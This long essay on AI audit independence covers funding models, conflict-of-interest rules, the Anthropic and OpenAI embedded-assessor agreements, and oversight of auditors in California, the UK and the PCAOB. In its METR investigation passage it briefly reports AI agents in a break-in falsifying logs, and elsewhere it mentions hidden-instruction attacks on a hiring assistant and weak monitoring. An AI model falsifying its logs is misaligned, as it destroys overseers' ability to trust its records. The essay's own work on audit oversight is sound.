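A harsher audit system could also deter companies from seeking audits. This is a serious concern where audits are voluntary, given what O'Neil hears from lawyers. HireVue told HR Brew, in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), that it had sought outside evaluations partly to build trust. A company with that aim has little reason to pay for a report that might damage trust.

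An auditor can cooperate with a company without depending on it for future contracts. Wilson and colleagues had the company's help and still kept their tests secret. In Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, plants with assigned auditors submitted reports about as often as plants that chose their own: 70% compared with 74% in the first year, and 70% compared with 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. The stricter, assigned auditors did not noticeably deter plants from submitting reports, although about three in ten plants submitted none under either system.

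## What makes an auditor independent in practice, and who should pay?

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. AI companies mostly still choose their own assessors. Readers need to know the terms of the work and the assessor's other ties to the company to judge how independent the assessor is. Accounting regulators have long written independence rules that outsiders can check, and most of those rules carry over to AI.

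### Rules an outsider can check

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to disclose their financial relationships, and want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and companies in either direction. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for the auditor who offers the gentlest ones. Financial auditors in the US have worked under similar rules since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron's collapse:

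| Rule | What an outsider would check | What Sarbanes-Oxley did |
|---|---|---|
| No financial stake | Whether the auditor, her firm or her close family hold shares in the auditee | Little; US securities rules already banned this |
| No auditing of one's own advice | What else the firm sold the auditee | Banned eight kinds of service to audit clients, including bookkeeping and the design of financial software |
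| Disclosure of ties | A public list of payments, past jobs and close relationships | Made companies tell investors when they approve other services from their auditor |
| Cooling-off | Dates of job moves between auditor and auditee | Barred a firm from auditing a company whose top finance executives had worked on its audit for that firm within the past year |
| Rotation | How long the same people have done the audit | Made the two most senior partners on an audit step aside after five years; the firm may stay |
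| No shopping for a favourable auditor | Who chose the auditor, and why the last one left | Gave the choice to independent directors instead of managers |
| Freedom of scope and method | Who can refuse a test or a request for records | Made it illegal for executives to coerce or mislead their auditor |
| Right to publish | Who can block, cut or delay the report | Added a published opinion on financial controls to the existing one on the accounts |

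The Act left the main conflict of interest in place, because listed companies still pay their auditors. Congress ordered a study of compulsory rotation of audit firms but didn't require rotation. The UK requires listed companies to change audit firms at least every 20 years.

The rule against auditing one's own advice should still allow the normal practice of checking whether recommendations were followed. For example, an auditor who recommends a filter against hidden instructions can return a year later to check whether the supplier of the city's hiring assistant has installed one. But if she designed the filter, she would be grading her own work, so somebody else should test it.

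An auditor's ties to a company can also be social. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, which also treat close personal relationships with a client's staff as conflicts.

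### Who chooses, and who can stop paying

Whose money pays for an audit matters less than who chooses the auditor and who can cut off the money after an unwelcome report:

| Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who can stop paying | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee | The auditee | The auditee | Leniency wins repeat business |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Member companies, by leaving the fund | Members may influence the managers |
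| A levy spent by a regulator | The regulator | The legislature | The regulator may grow close to the companies that fund it |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, or the company if it drops its cover | Insurers care only about harms that lead to claims |
| Philanthropy | The donor, or the assessor itself | The donor | The money is limited and unpredictable |

Most outside auditors of algorithms take fees from the organizations they audit, and a company may keep paying its auditor even if it sees the conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026),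 Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so a harsh evaluation could hurt that business.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each leading developer would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million if it gave 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. One such contribution would more than pay for an AAL-3 audit. It would be much smaller than the average of at least $200 million a year that Anthropic alone plans to spend on its work with Accenture, though that money is for building capacity as well as for evaluations.

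Under a pooled fund, a company that dislikes one assessor can stop paying that assessor only by leaving the fund, which it can do if membership is voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with a protected channel through which assessors can report interference. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. Since the Forum belongs to the developers, its members should settle the rules for appointing the fund's managers before the first payment.

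A compulsory levy prevents a company from dropping its auditor only if the company can't switch to another regulator. US national banks pay fees to their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which stations examiners inside the largest of them. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, but before the 2008 financial crisis some banks could change supervisors. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That office depended on fees from the lenders it oversaw, and Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. A levy for AI audits should therefore go to a single regulator, or at least to one that the company can't choose.

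An insurer has good reason to want an accurate audit, because it pays if the auditor misses something. Koivula and Tlaie suggest lower premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments. They acknowledge that the worst AI risks are hard to insure because such risks could affect the whole world at once, and they want liability laws specifying who pays for harm. An insurer would also have little interest in applicants who never learn that the city's assistant ranked them unfairly, because those applicants won't make a claim.

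Donors have filled much of the funding gap so far. Their money frees assessors from relying on fees from the companies they audit, but a donor who has invested in AI companies creates a different conflict of interest. Donor-funded assessors also still need a company's permission to see anything confidential. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence, because it doesn't depend much on them. An assessor that does all its work inside a developer is much more vulnerable to losing access.

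### The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements

The two leading examples of such programmes date from this autumn. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), details Anthropic's terms for six METR staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the conditions of its agreement.

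| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, model architecture | Selected models, records and staff; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Scope | Levels of risk, incidents, and how safeguards work in practice | A different subject for each assessor; METR sets its own priorities within one large training run |
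| Veto | None over publication | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Only set categories of information, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, at OpenAI's request |
| Delay | 春夏冬 mentions none | OpenAI may request one |
| Payment | Talks about METR covering part of the work with its own funds | None for Transluce; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
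| Termination | 春夏冬 mentions no notice period or end date | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo; Transluce mentions no rule on ending early |

Anthropic's terms come closer to letting assessors choose what to examine and publish what they find. METR's team can watch training and safeguards as they run, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than promised.

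The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most damaging clause in Transluce's agreement. Most of the agents in July's break-in at Hugging Face ran on such a model. If Transluce had tested that model under these terms and found a serious problem, it could have told OpenAI but not the public.

Another unusual clause in Apollo's agreement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumour, but it also lets OpenAI block an accurate statement that Apollo can't prove any other way. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined to attest to it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the arrangement.

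OpenAI's terms are better in some respects. Its published protocols cover conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no fee. Its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take complaints there too. The committee isn't a regulator, but it doesn't report to the managers whose work Transluce examines.

A delay before publication is reasonable if an attacker could exploit what the assessor found. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors already included time to fix findings before publication. The agreement should set a maximum delay, since a company that can keep asking for more time has something close to a veto over publication.

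METR's work with Anthropic gives some evidence of how much a company's veto affects an audit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claims on METR's behalf. Anthropic could block publication or cut any part of the review, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. They had also seen a private version of the risk report, which made the monitoring look weaker than the public version did.

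That is a good sign, but when a company can veto publication, readers see only the reviews it has approved. By November the terms for a second review had improved. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted parts. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

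Each company picked its own assessor, so neither arrangement prevents shopping for a favourable one, and neither seems to require rotation. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges objected in September that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority whenever it liked, and the terms that 春夏冬 describes do not resolve this objection. Anthropic hopes eventually to give several assessors the same access, which would at least make it harder to drop one quietly.

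Unlike the other three, Goodfire produces its findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but if it later audited the training methods it had helped to improve, it would be auditing its own advice.

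### Three scales for independence

An assessor with no financial ties to the auditee can still depend on it for tools and evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

The first scale scores auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation that the auditee pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the auditee appoints and pays her and she has enforceable rights of access.

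The second concerns the technical basis, or "substrate", of any AI tools the auditor uses. The grade falls as these tools share more with the audited system, such as its underlying model, alignment data, filters or servers. It is 0 if the auditor uses the audited model to check itself and 3 if a person repeats the check by hand.

The third concerns who could have altered the evidence. The AI system's own account of its actions gets 0. Logs that the system can't change, but its provider can, get 1. Records that nobody can change unnoticed once they are logged get 2. Records made inside protected hardware, which also prevents anyone from fabricating them before they are logged, get 3. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because even a well-paid outsider with unrelated tools can reach a false conclusion from forged logs.

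The second scale is the least familiar, and it rests on some simple probability. Suppose that the system and the auditor's AI tool each overlook a given kind of fault with probability *p*, and that their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The probability that both miss the fault is:

*p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If the system and the tool each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 4% of the time. That rises to 12% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and to 20% if the correlation is perfect, in which case the tool adds nothing. A tool that misses 40% of faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the system's, leaves only 8% undetected by both, so it can be a better choice than a stronger tool whose misses are correlated with the system's.

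More copies of the same tool don't help much. If *n* tools have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten tools are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never make them worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, so buying tools from different companies isn't a complete remedy. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, human programmers separately wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and these also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

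In the city's case, the auditor might use an AI tool to read thousands of CVs and flag candidates whom the assistant ranked too low. If her tool runs on the same general-purpose model as the assistant, and that model undervalues foreign degrees, she will probably find nothing wrong with how the assistant ranks candidates who hold them.

METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer would score badly on these scales. METR is a separate organisation, but no outside authority had appointed it. The AI agents that did most of its reading used the same model as some of the attackers, so that part of the work would score 0 or little more on the second scale. OpenAI controlled the logs, which would normally mean a 1 for evidence, and the agents under investigation had falsified some of those logs. Yet the report was far more informative than most audits of AI. The low scores are most useful for identifying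 which findings somebody should recheck by other means.

Auditors can't always avoid using the auditee's tools. For example, OpenAI is unlikely to let METR send confidential transcripts to a model on a competitor's servers. Auditors could instead run an open-weight model on the auditee's premises, or have people repeat the checks behind their main conclusions, which is slower but needs no unusual technology.

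Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is an illustration rather than a measurement because it depends on assumptions, including that 90% of the misses of an auditor from the same model family have a common cause. They also say that a high grade doesn't make an audit good, because it can't show that the auditor asked the right questions or that genuine records are complete. For example, making the partial transcripts that METR first received tamper-proof would not have made them more complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state separately what population each important record came from and what it leaves out.

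### Too few experts for strict separation

Many of the people who could audit a frontier developer have worked for one. Koivula and Tlaie point out that these people may still hold shares in their former employer that they can't yet sell. Banning anyone with such ties could leave too few auditors, and Gyges already considers METR too small to check Anthropic.

How many qualified people a ban excludes depends on how widely it applies. Suppose there are 60 qualified people and three developers, with 20 people tied to each. An industry-wide ban would exclude all 60, while a ban on auditing one's own former employer would leave 40 for every audit. Under the narrower ban, however, somebody with shares in one developer may gain if a competitor gets a bad report. The ban therefore has to cover shares in competitors as well as in the auditee, and people who can't sell their shares would have to wait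 until they can before doing those audits.

Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia, in which several organisations pool specialists whom none could employ alone. A consortium could include experts from outside the AI industry. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report with the help of 110 pages of extra material and the company's answers to more than 70 questions.

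Buck distinguishes assessors who generate facts, for example by attacking a filter and counting the failures, from those who analyse evidence and judge how large the risk is. Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both, since the skills are different. A former employee of the developer could attack the filter if somebody without ties to the developer can rerun a sample of the attacks. The overall risk judgement is harder to repeat, particularly if it rests on private facts, so the people who make it should meet the strictest independence rules.

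Requiring auditors to disclose their ties is easier than banning those ties. Disclosure works acceptably for past jobs and friendships, which are common in a small field and vary a great deal in importance. It works less well for financial ties. If a report discloses that its lead author owns $200,000 of the auditee's shares, readers know to be careful, but they can't tell which of her judgements to discount or by how much. Selling the shares or giving the job to a colleague would solve the problem without much difficulty.

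Rotation and long cooling-off periods make audits harder to staff when experts are scarce, and a new team may need months to understand a developer's systems. The shortage is a fair reason to relax those two rules for a few years, but it doesn't justify letting a company keep a veto or an unlimited right to redact, because removing those powers doesn't require more auditors.

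## Who should oversee the auditors?

An auditor with no ties to the company she examines can still do a bad job. She may lack the skill to find a fault, or skip tests because nobody will notice. She may spend so long among the company's engineers that she comes to share their assumptions. The city that bought the hiring assistant can find out who paid her, but it usually can't judge her work, because a careless auditor's clean report reads much like a careful one's.

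Suppose that 40 out of 100 AI hiring assistants have a serious flaw. A careful auditor finds it nine times in ten, a careless one three times in ten, and neither raises false alarms. If each of them examined all 100 products, the careful auditor would issue 64 clean reports, 4 of them (6%) on flawed products. The careless one would issue 88, 28 of them (32%) on flawed products. A buyer with a single clean report can't tell which error rate applies. Suppliers may also prefer the careless auditor because more products pass.

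### The tools an overseer has

Entry requirements, such as an exam or a minimum amount of experience, keep out people who plainly can't do the work. Accreditation goes further, because an authority examines an audit firm's competence, procedures and conflicts of interest, and formally recognises the firm if it passes. Both tools mostly concern what an auditor is able to do, so they don't show whether she ran the tests she reported last week. An overseer has to re-check finished audits to find that out, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Complaints cost less, but they depend on somebody seeing the audit and suspecting a problem.

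The smaller the penalty, the more audits the overseer has to re-check. In the earlier example, a lenient report was worth $150,000 in expected business, and exposure would cost the auditor $1.5 million. If the overseer picks audits at random and always recognises a lenient report, re-checking slightly more than 10% of audits makes leniency unprofitable. If it recognises only half of lenient reports, it has to re-check more than 20%. If the only penalty were a temporary loss of registration that cost the auditor $300,000, an overseer that always recognises leniency would have to re-check more than half of all audits. An overseer that recognises it only half the time would have to re-check every audit just to cancel out the auditor's expected gain.

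### Certifying the certifiers

Accreditation is the most developed form of oversight for AI auditors. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses. A certification body audits the organisation against that standard, and a national accreditation body assesses the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets AI-specific requirements for certification bodies, in addition to those in an older standard for certifiers of all management systems.

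NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, has reproduced many of the clauses in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. If it has done a company's internal audits in the past, the usual remedy is to wait two years before certifying that company.

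The rules on competence require every auditor to be able to apply knowledge of AI and of auditing, but only the team as a whole needs technical knowledge of the client's field. When there are signs of serious harm to people, the team must together be able to trace them back to the part of the management system responsible. Auditors of the hiring assistant's supplier, for example, might have to work out from a run of complaints by older applicants that nobody had tested the last update for age bias.

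The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the UK's accreditation body. It gave its first accreditation for certifying AI management systems to BSI, the national standards body, which also sells certification, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). The pilot has ended and other certifiers can now apply, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

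These certificates cover how a company manages AI, not the AI itself. The supplier could hold one and still sell an assistant that marks down older applicants, as long as the supplier had suitable procedures for finding such faults and followed them. ISO notes that broader schemes for certifying AI products can incorporate 42006, and such schemes would come closer to what the city needs. Official recognition of a certifier also guarantees less than it seems to. TÜV Rheinland was officially designated throughout the years when it visited PIP's factory without inspecting an implant.

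### The UK starts with individuals

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. The government could certify or register individual professionals, certify particular processes such as a bias audit, or rely on the accreditation of firms. It chose to start with individuals.

The government's objection to the other two is mostly that it is too early for them. Few standards exist for an accreditor to apply, and assurance firms offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write. Certifying a process could suggest agreement on best practice where there is none, and could discourage firms from changing a method once it is certified. Certification can also be expensive. The roadmap cites a survey which found that approval under a certification scheme for cybersecurity products took six months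 to a year on average, and that many firms stayed out because of the cost.

The UK market already has an estimated 524 companies and 12,500 workers, but the government concedes that the quality of what they sell is unclear. Research for the roadmap by the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms train their own auditors because outside courses cost too much or have little practical use. The research also found that auditors need to be able to judge AI's wider effects on society as well as technical compliance.

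Progress has been slow. A consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, will write a code of ethics and a skills framework, but ministers only announced the consortium in June 2026, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. *One year on*, by techUK, the technology trade body that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, describes both as still in progress. The code will be voluntary, and professional certification or registration would come later, probably for auditors first.

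The private market has moved faster on certifying auditors. In September 2025 the government could find no certificate of competence in AI assurance from a UKAS-accredited organisation. PECB (2026), a certification company, has since announced that UKAS accredited its certificates for people who audit AI management systems, effective 18 August.

Certifying individuals first makes sense for a young field, since a certificate should cost less than accrediting a firm and stays with the auditor when she changes jobs. But certification controls only some of what makes an audit good. A well-qualified auditor will still do a poor job if her employer gives her only two days to audit the city's assistant.

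### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bans some audits by unregistered people. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency will run both. The final texts appear in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026):

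| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law | Auditors that apply for designation as an IVO |
| Duties | Register; follow widely recognised standards where they exist; give the auditee a signed report that includes the audit's limits; keep the evidence for 10 years | Show expertise, sound methods and independence; report every year on methods, funding and governance |
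| Prohibitions | Conflicts of interest; auditing one's own work; seeking a job with the auditee during the audit; retaliating against whistleblowers | Fees that depend on the result; control by the assessed company |
| Sanctions | Removal from the registry, after notice and a chance to correct or contest the matter; referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of designation, under procedures that the agency has to write |
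| Dates | Registry due by 1 January 2029; ban on unregistered audits from that day | In effect from 1 January 2027; criteria and procedures due by 1 January 2028 |

AB 1405 requires auditors to register, which is a weak entry requirement. Auditors supply a description of their services, any accreditations they hold and a standard operating procedure, and the agency publishes these with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. Auditors must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The law requires audit teams to be competent, but it doesn't require the agency to test their competence before issuing a registration number.

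The agency may investigate when somebody reports a violation, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. It doesn't require anyone to publish the audit report either, so the applicants whom the city's assistant ranked would have little basis for a complaint even if the audit was very poor. The people most likely to complain are the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. New York also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring-audit law, and its enforcement missed most of the possible violations that the State Comptroller found. California's requirement to keep evidence for ten years would at least allow someone to re-check old audits.

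The legislature also relaxed the rule on changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for an auditee within 12 months of finishing the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can't seek or negotiate for a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit, but she can start the day after it ends. An audit firm must also keep people off an audit if, as employees of the auditee during the previous year, they had an important role in its subject matter.

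AB 1405 has the auditor describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from recommending specific solutions, though they can point out opportunities for improvement. The Californian approach is more useful to a small supplier that doesn't know how to fix a fault, but the ISO approach makes it less likely that an auditor will later have to judge her own advice. California bans auditors from evaluating systems or controls that they "materially designed", but giving a detailed recommendation may or may not count as design.

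SB 813 doesn't require companies to hire an IVO or auditors to become one. It leaves a long-standing conflict of interest in place by letting IVOs take market-rate fees from the companies they assess. The agency must write procedures for suspending IVOs, and these must take account of factors including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, missing records and poor cybersecurity. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

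Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious. One would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Another, described in the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed in injury cases that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because a certificate that protected companies in court would have given them even more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

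The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed SB 813 partly because the state might lend its credibility to weak auditors. The Alliance represents companies that IVOs might assess, and it would prefer that those companies assess their own risks. But it is correct that the bill's text requires no minimum experience, record of similar work, accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods. How strict the requirements are will depend on the criteria the agency writes by 2028. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI, a member of the Alliance, called the two laws a step in the right direction, and that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology described them as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

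### Virginia considers a licence

Virginia's HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a joint commission of legislators to study whether the state should have a framework for organisations that assess whether AI systems follow best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what the framework would cost. If it recommended a framework, it also had to evaluate a licensing scheme and whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency or another body could run it. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI laws, predicts a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

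A licence can be a much stronger entry requirement than California's registration if the licensing body tests applicants, but that body then has to know more than they do. Mirshahi (2026) reports in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* that a state watchdog found unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks. The legislature had named the criticised agency as a possible licensor.

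### An auditor of auditors

None of these laws or plans has a public body routinely re-check finished AI audits, as happens with financial audits in the US. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits are unlikely to make AI companies accountable without well-designed institutions around them. One commonly proposed institution is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

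A firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits companies listed in the US. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and other active firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, mostly those where they expect problems and a few at random. They read the working papers and question the audit team to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for her opinion, but they don't repeat the whole audit. The board then publishes its findings without naming the audited companies. It keeps criticisms of the firm's general quality control confidential for a year, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then. The board can also fine auditors or bar them from the work.

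After two decades of inspections, inspectors still find many deficient audits. They judged that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence in 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms the figure was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Inspectors look for risky audits, so these figures are not estimates for all audits, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But the figures reflect poorly on the quality of auditing. They are also a reason to have inspectors, because investors who read only the auditors' opinions could not have detected these deficiencies.

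It is harder to establish whether inspection improves audits, because nobody assigned inspections at random. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the US, some of them in countries that refused to let the board inspect them. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) uses the staggered start of inspections and finds that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once oversight had begun. This is evidence that investors trusted the figures more, but it doesn't directly show that the figures were more accurate.

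The results of the two studies are consistent with those of the Gujarat experiment, although that experiment combined re-checks with other reforms. Together, they are reasonable evidence that auditors are more careful when someone may inspect their work. The size of the effect for AI audits is unknown.

An AI version of the board would face two difficulties that the PCAOB didn't. The PCAOB's inspectors can compare an audit with detailed auditing standards, but an inspector of AI audits would often have only her own opinion of what makes a good audit. She would also need working papers that may contain a developer's secrets or applicants' medical histories. Both problems are smaller for narrow audits. An inspector could take the auditor's records for the city's assistant, recalculate the impact ratio and repeat 50 of the 400 hidden-instruction attacks. A board could begin with checks like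 these and leave judgements about governance until standards exist. It would need a legal right to see the evidence, since an auditor's contract with her client may forbid her to share it.

### What AI auditors themselves want

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations working on algorithmic audits or closely related topics. They received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leading figures. They made six recommendations based on the results, including mandatory independent audits against clear standards, notice to people when an algorithm is used to make decisions about them, and a direct role in audits for the people it is most likely to harm.

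They were more cautious about oversight, recommending formal evaluation of auditors and only "potentially" accreditation. They also wanted laws to require disclosure of the main audit findings so that other auditors could review them. This would be a cheap way to re-check audits and would need no new agency. If California required it, a rival auditor or a university could notice that the city's report used the median when the officer reads only the top twenty names. The survey is from 2022, before most of the present laws, and auditors stand to gain from compulsory audits. Their doubts about accreditation are more persuasive because established auditors would benefit if it kept competitors out.

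### Whom oversight could shut out

Complying with entry rules often costs a small firm about as much as it costs a large one. If insurance, fees and paperwork cost $100,000 a year, a firm that does five audits a year has to recover $20,000 from each, while one that does 200 has to recover $500. Insurance could be an even greater burden for specialists because, according to NABCB's checklist, ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier's cover to be in proportion to its clients' turnover. A five-person firm that certifies a very large developer would therefore need a very large policy or some equivalent.

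AB 1405 favours accountants more directly. Licensed accountants have to register like other auditors, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports, independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards do require competence, but they weren't written with language models in mind. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the state's accountancy board, which investigates. The arrangement avoids duplicate rules, and accountancy's independence standards are stricter than much of what AI auditors follow today. However, two auditors of the same assistant could answer to different overseers, one of which may know little about AI.

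Losing small firms isn't always bad. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On average, these firms were worse than the small firms that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more willing to warn that a company might fail. The same may not hold for AI auditing, because some of its best specialists work in very small organisations. An overseer could accredit them for a single subject, such as attacks on filters, and scale its fees to their revenue. AB 1405 caps total fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require lower fees for small firms.

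Journalists and academics who audit systems uninvited are more at risk from a badly drafted ban. No licensing body had approved Buolamwini and Raji when they tested Amazon's facial-recognition tool. AB 1405 probably does not restrict such work, because a researcher who sends invented CVs to the city's assistant is testing its outputs, not the internal controls that state law requires. But the wording could be safer. The ban applies to any "person", while the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. If a court read the ban broadly, it could cover a researcher working on her own account, who might not be eligible to register.

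The Transparency Coalition describes the law as banning any unregistered person from conducting an AI audit, which is broader than what the text bans. A cautious university lawyer could easily make the same mistake. The agency can and should issue a regulation exempting unpaid public-interest testing. A better general rule would be to let anybody test an AI system and publish the results, and to require accreditation only for audits that a company uses to prove it obeys the law.

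### Keeping the overseer honest

An overseer can also become too close to the auditors. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from board employees, some of whom had moved to the firm or hoped to. KPMG staff then reviewed and improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges that also covered cheating on internal exams. A cooling-off period would have helped. More random selection at short notice would have helped too, by making a leaked list less useful.

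Influence can also be legal. An overseer of AI auditors will need advice from the companies and audit firms that know the technology, and both the British consortium and California's working groups include them from the start. The overseer cannot write a standard without their knowledge, but it needs that knowledge less when deciding whether a particular auditor broke the rules, so people with no clients in the industry should make those decisions.

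Protecting an overseer from industry can leave it exposed to politicians. The PCAOB is funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so they can't withhold money after an unwelcome report, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the Commission, although the provision was dropped in the Senate. An overseer of AI auditors could also be politically vulnerable, because powerful companies would criticize it and few voters would have heard of it.

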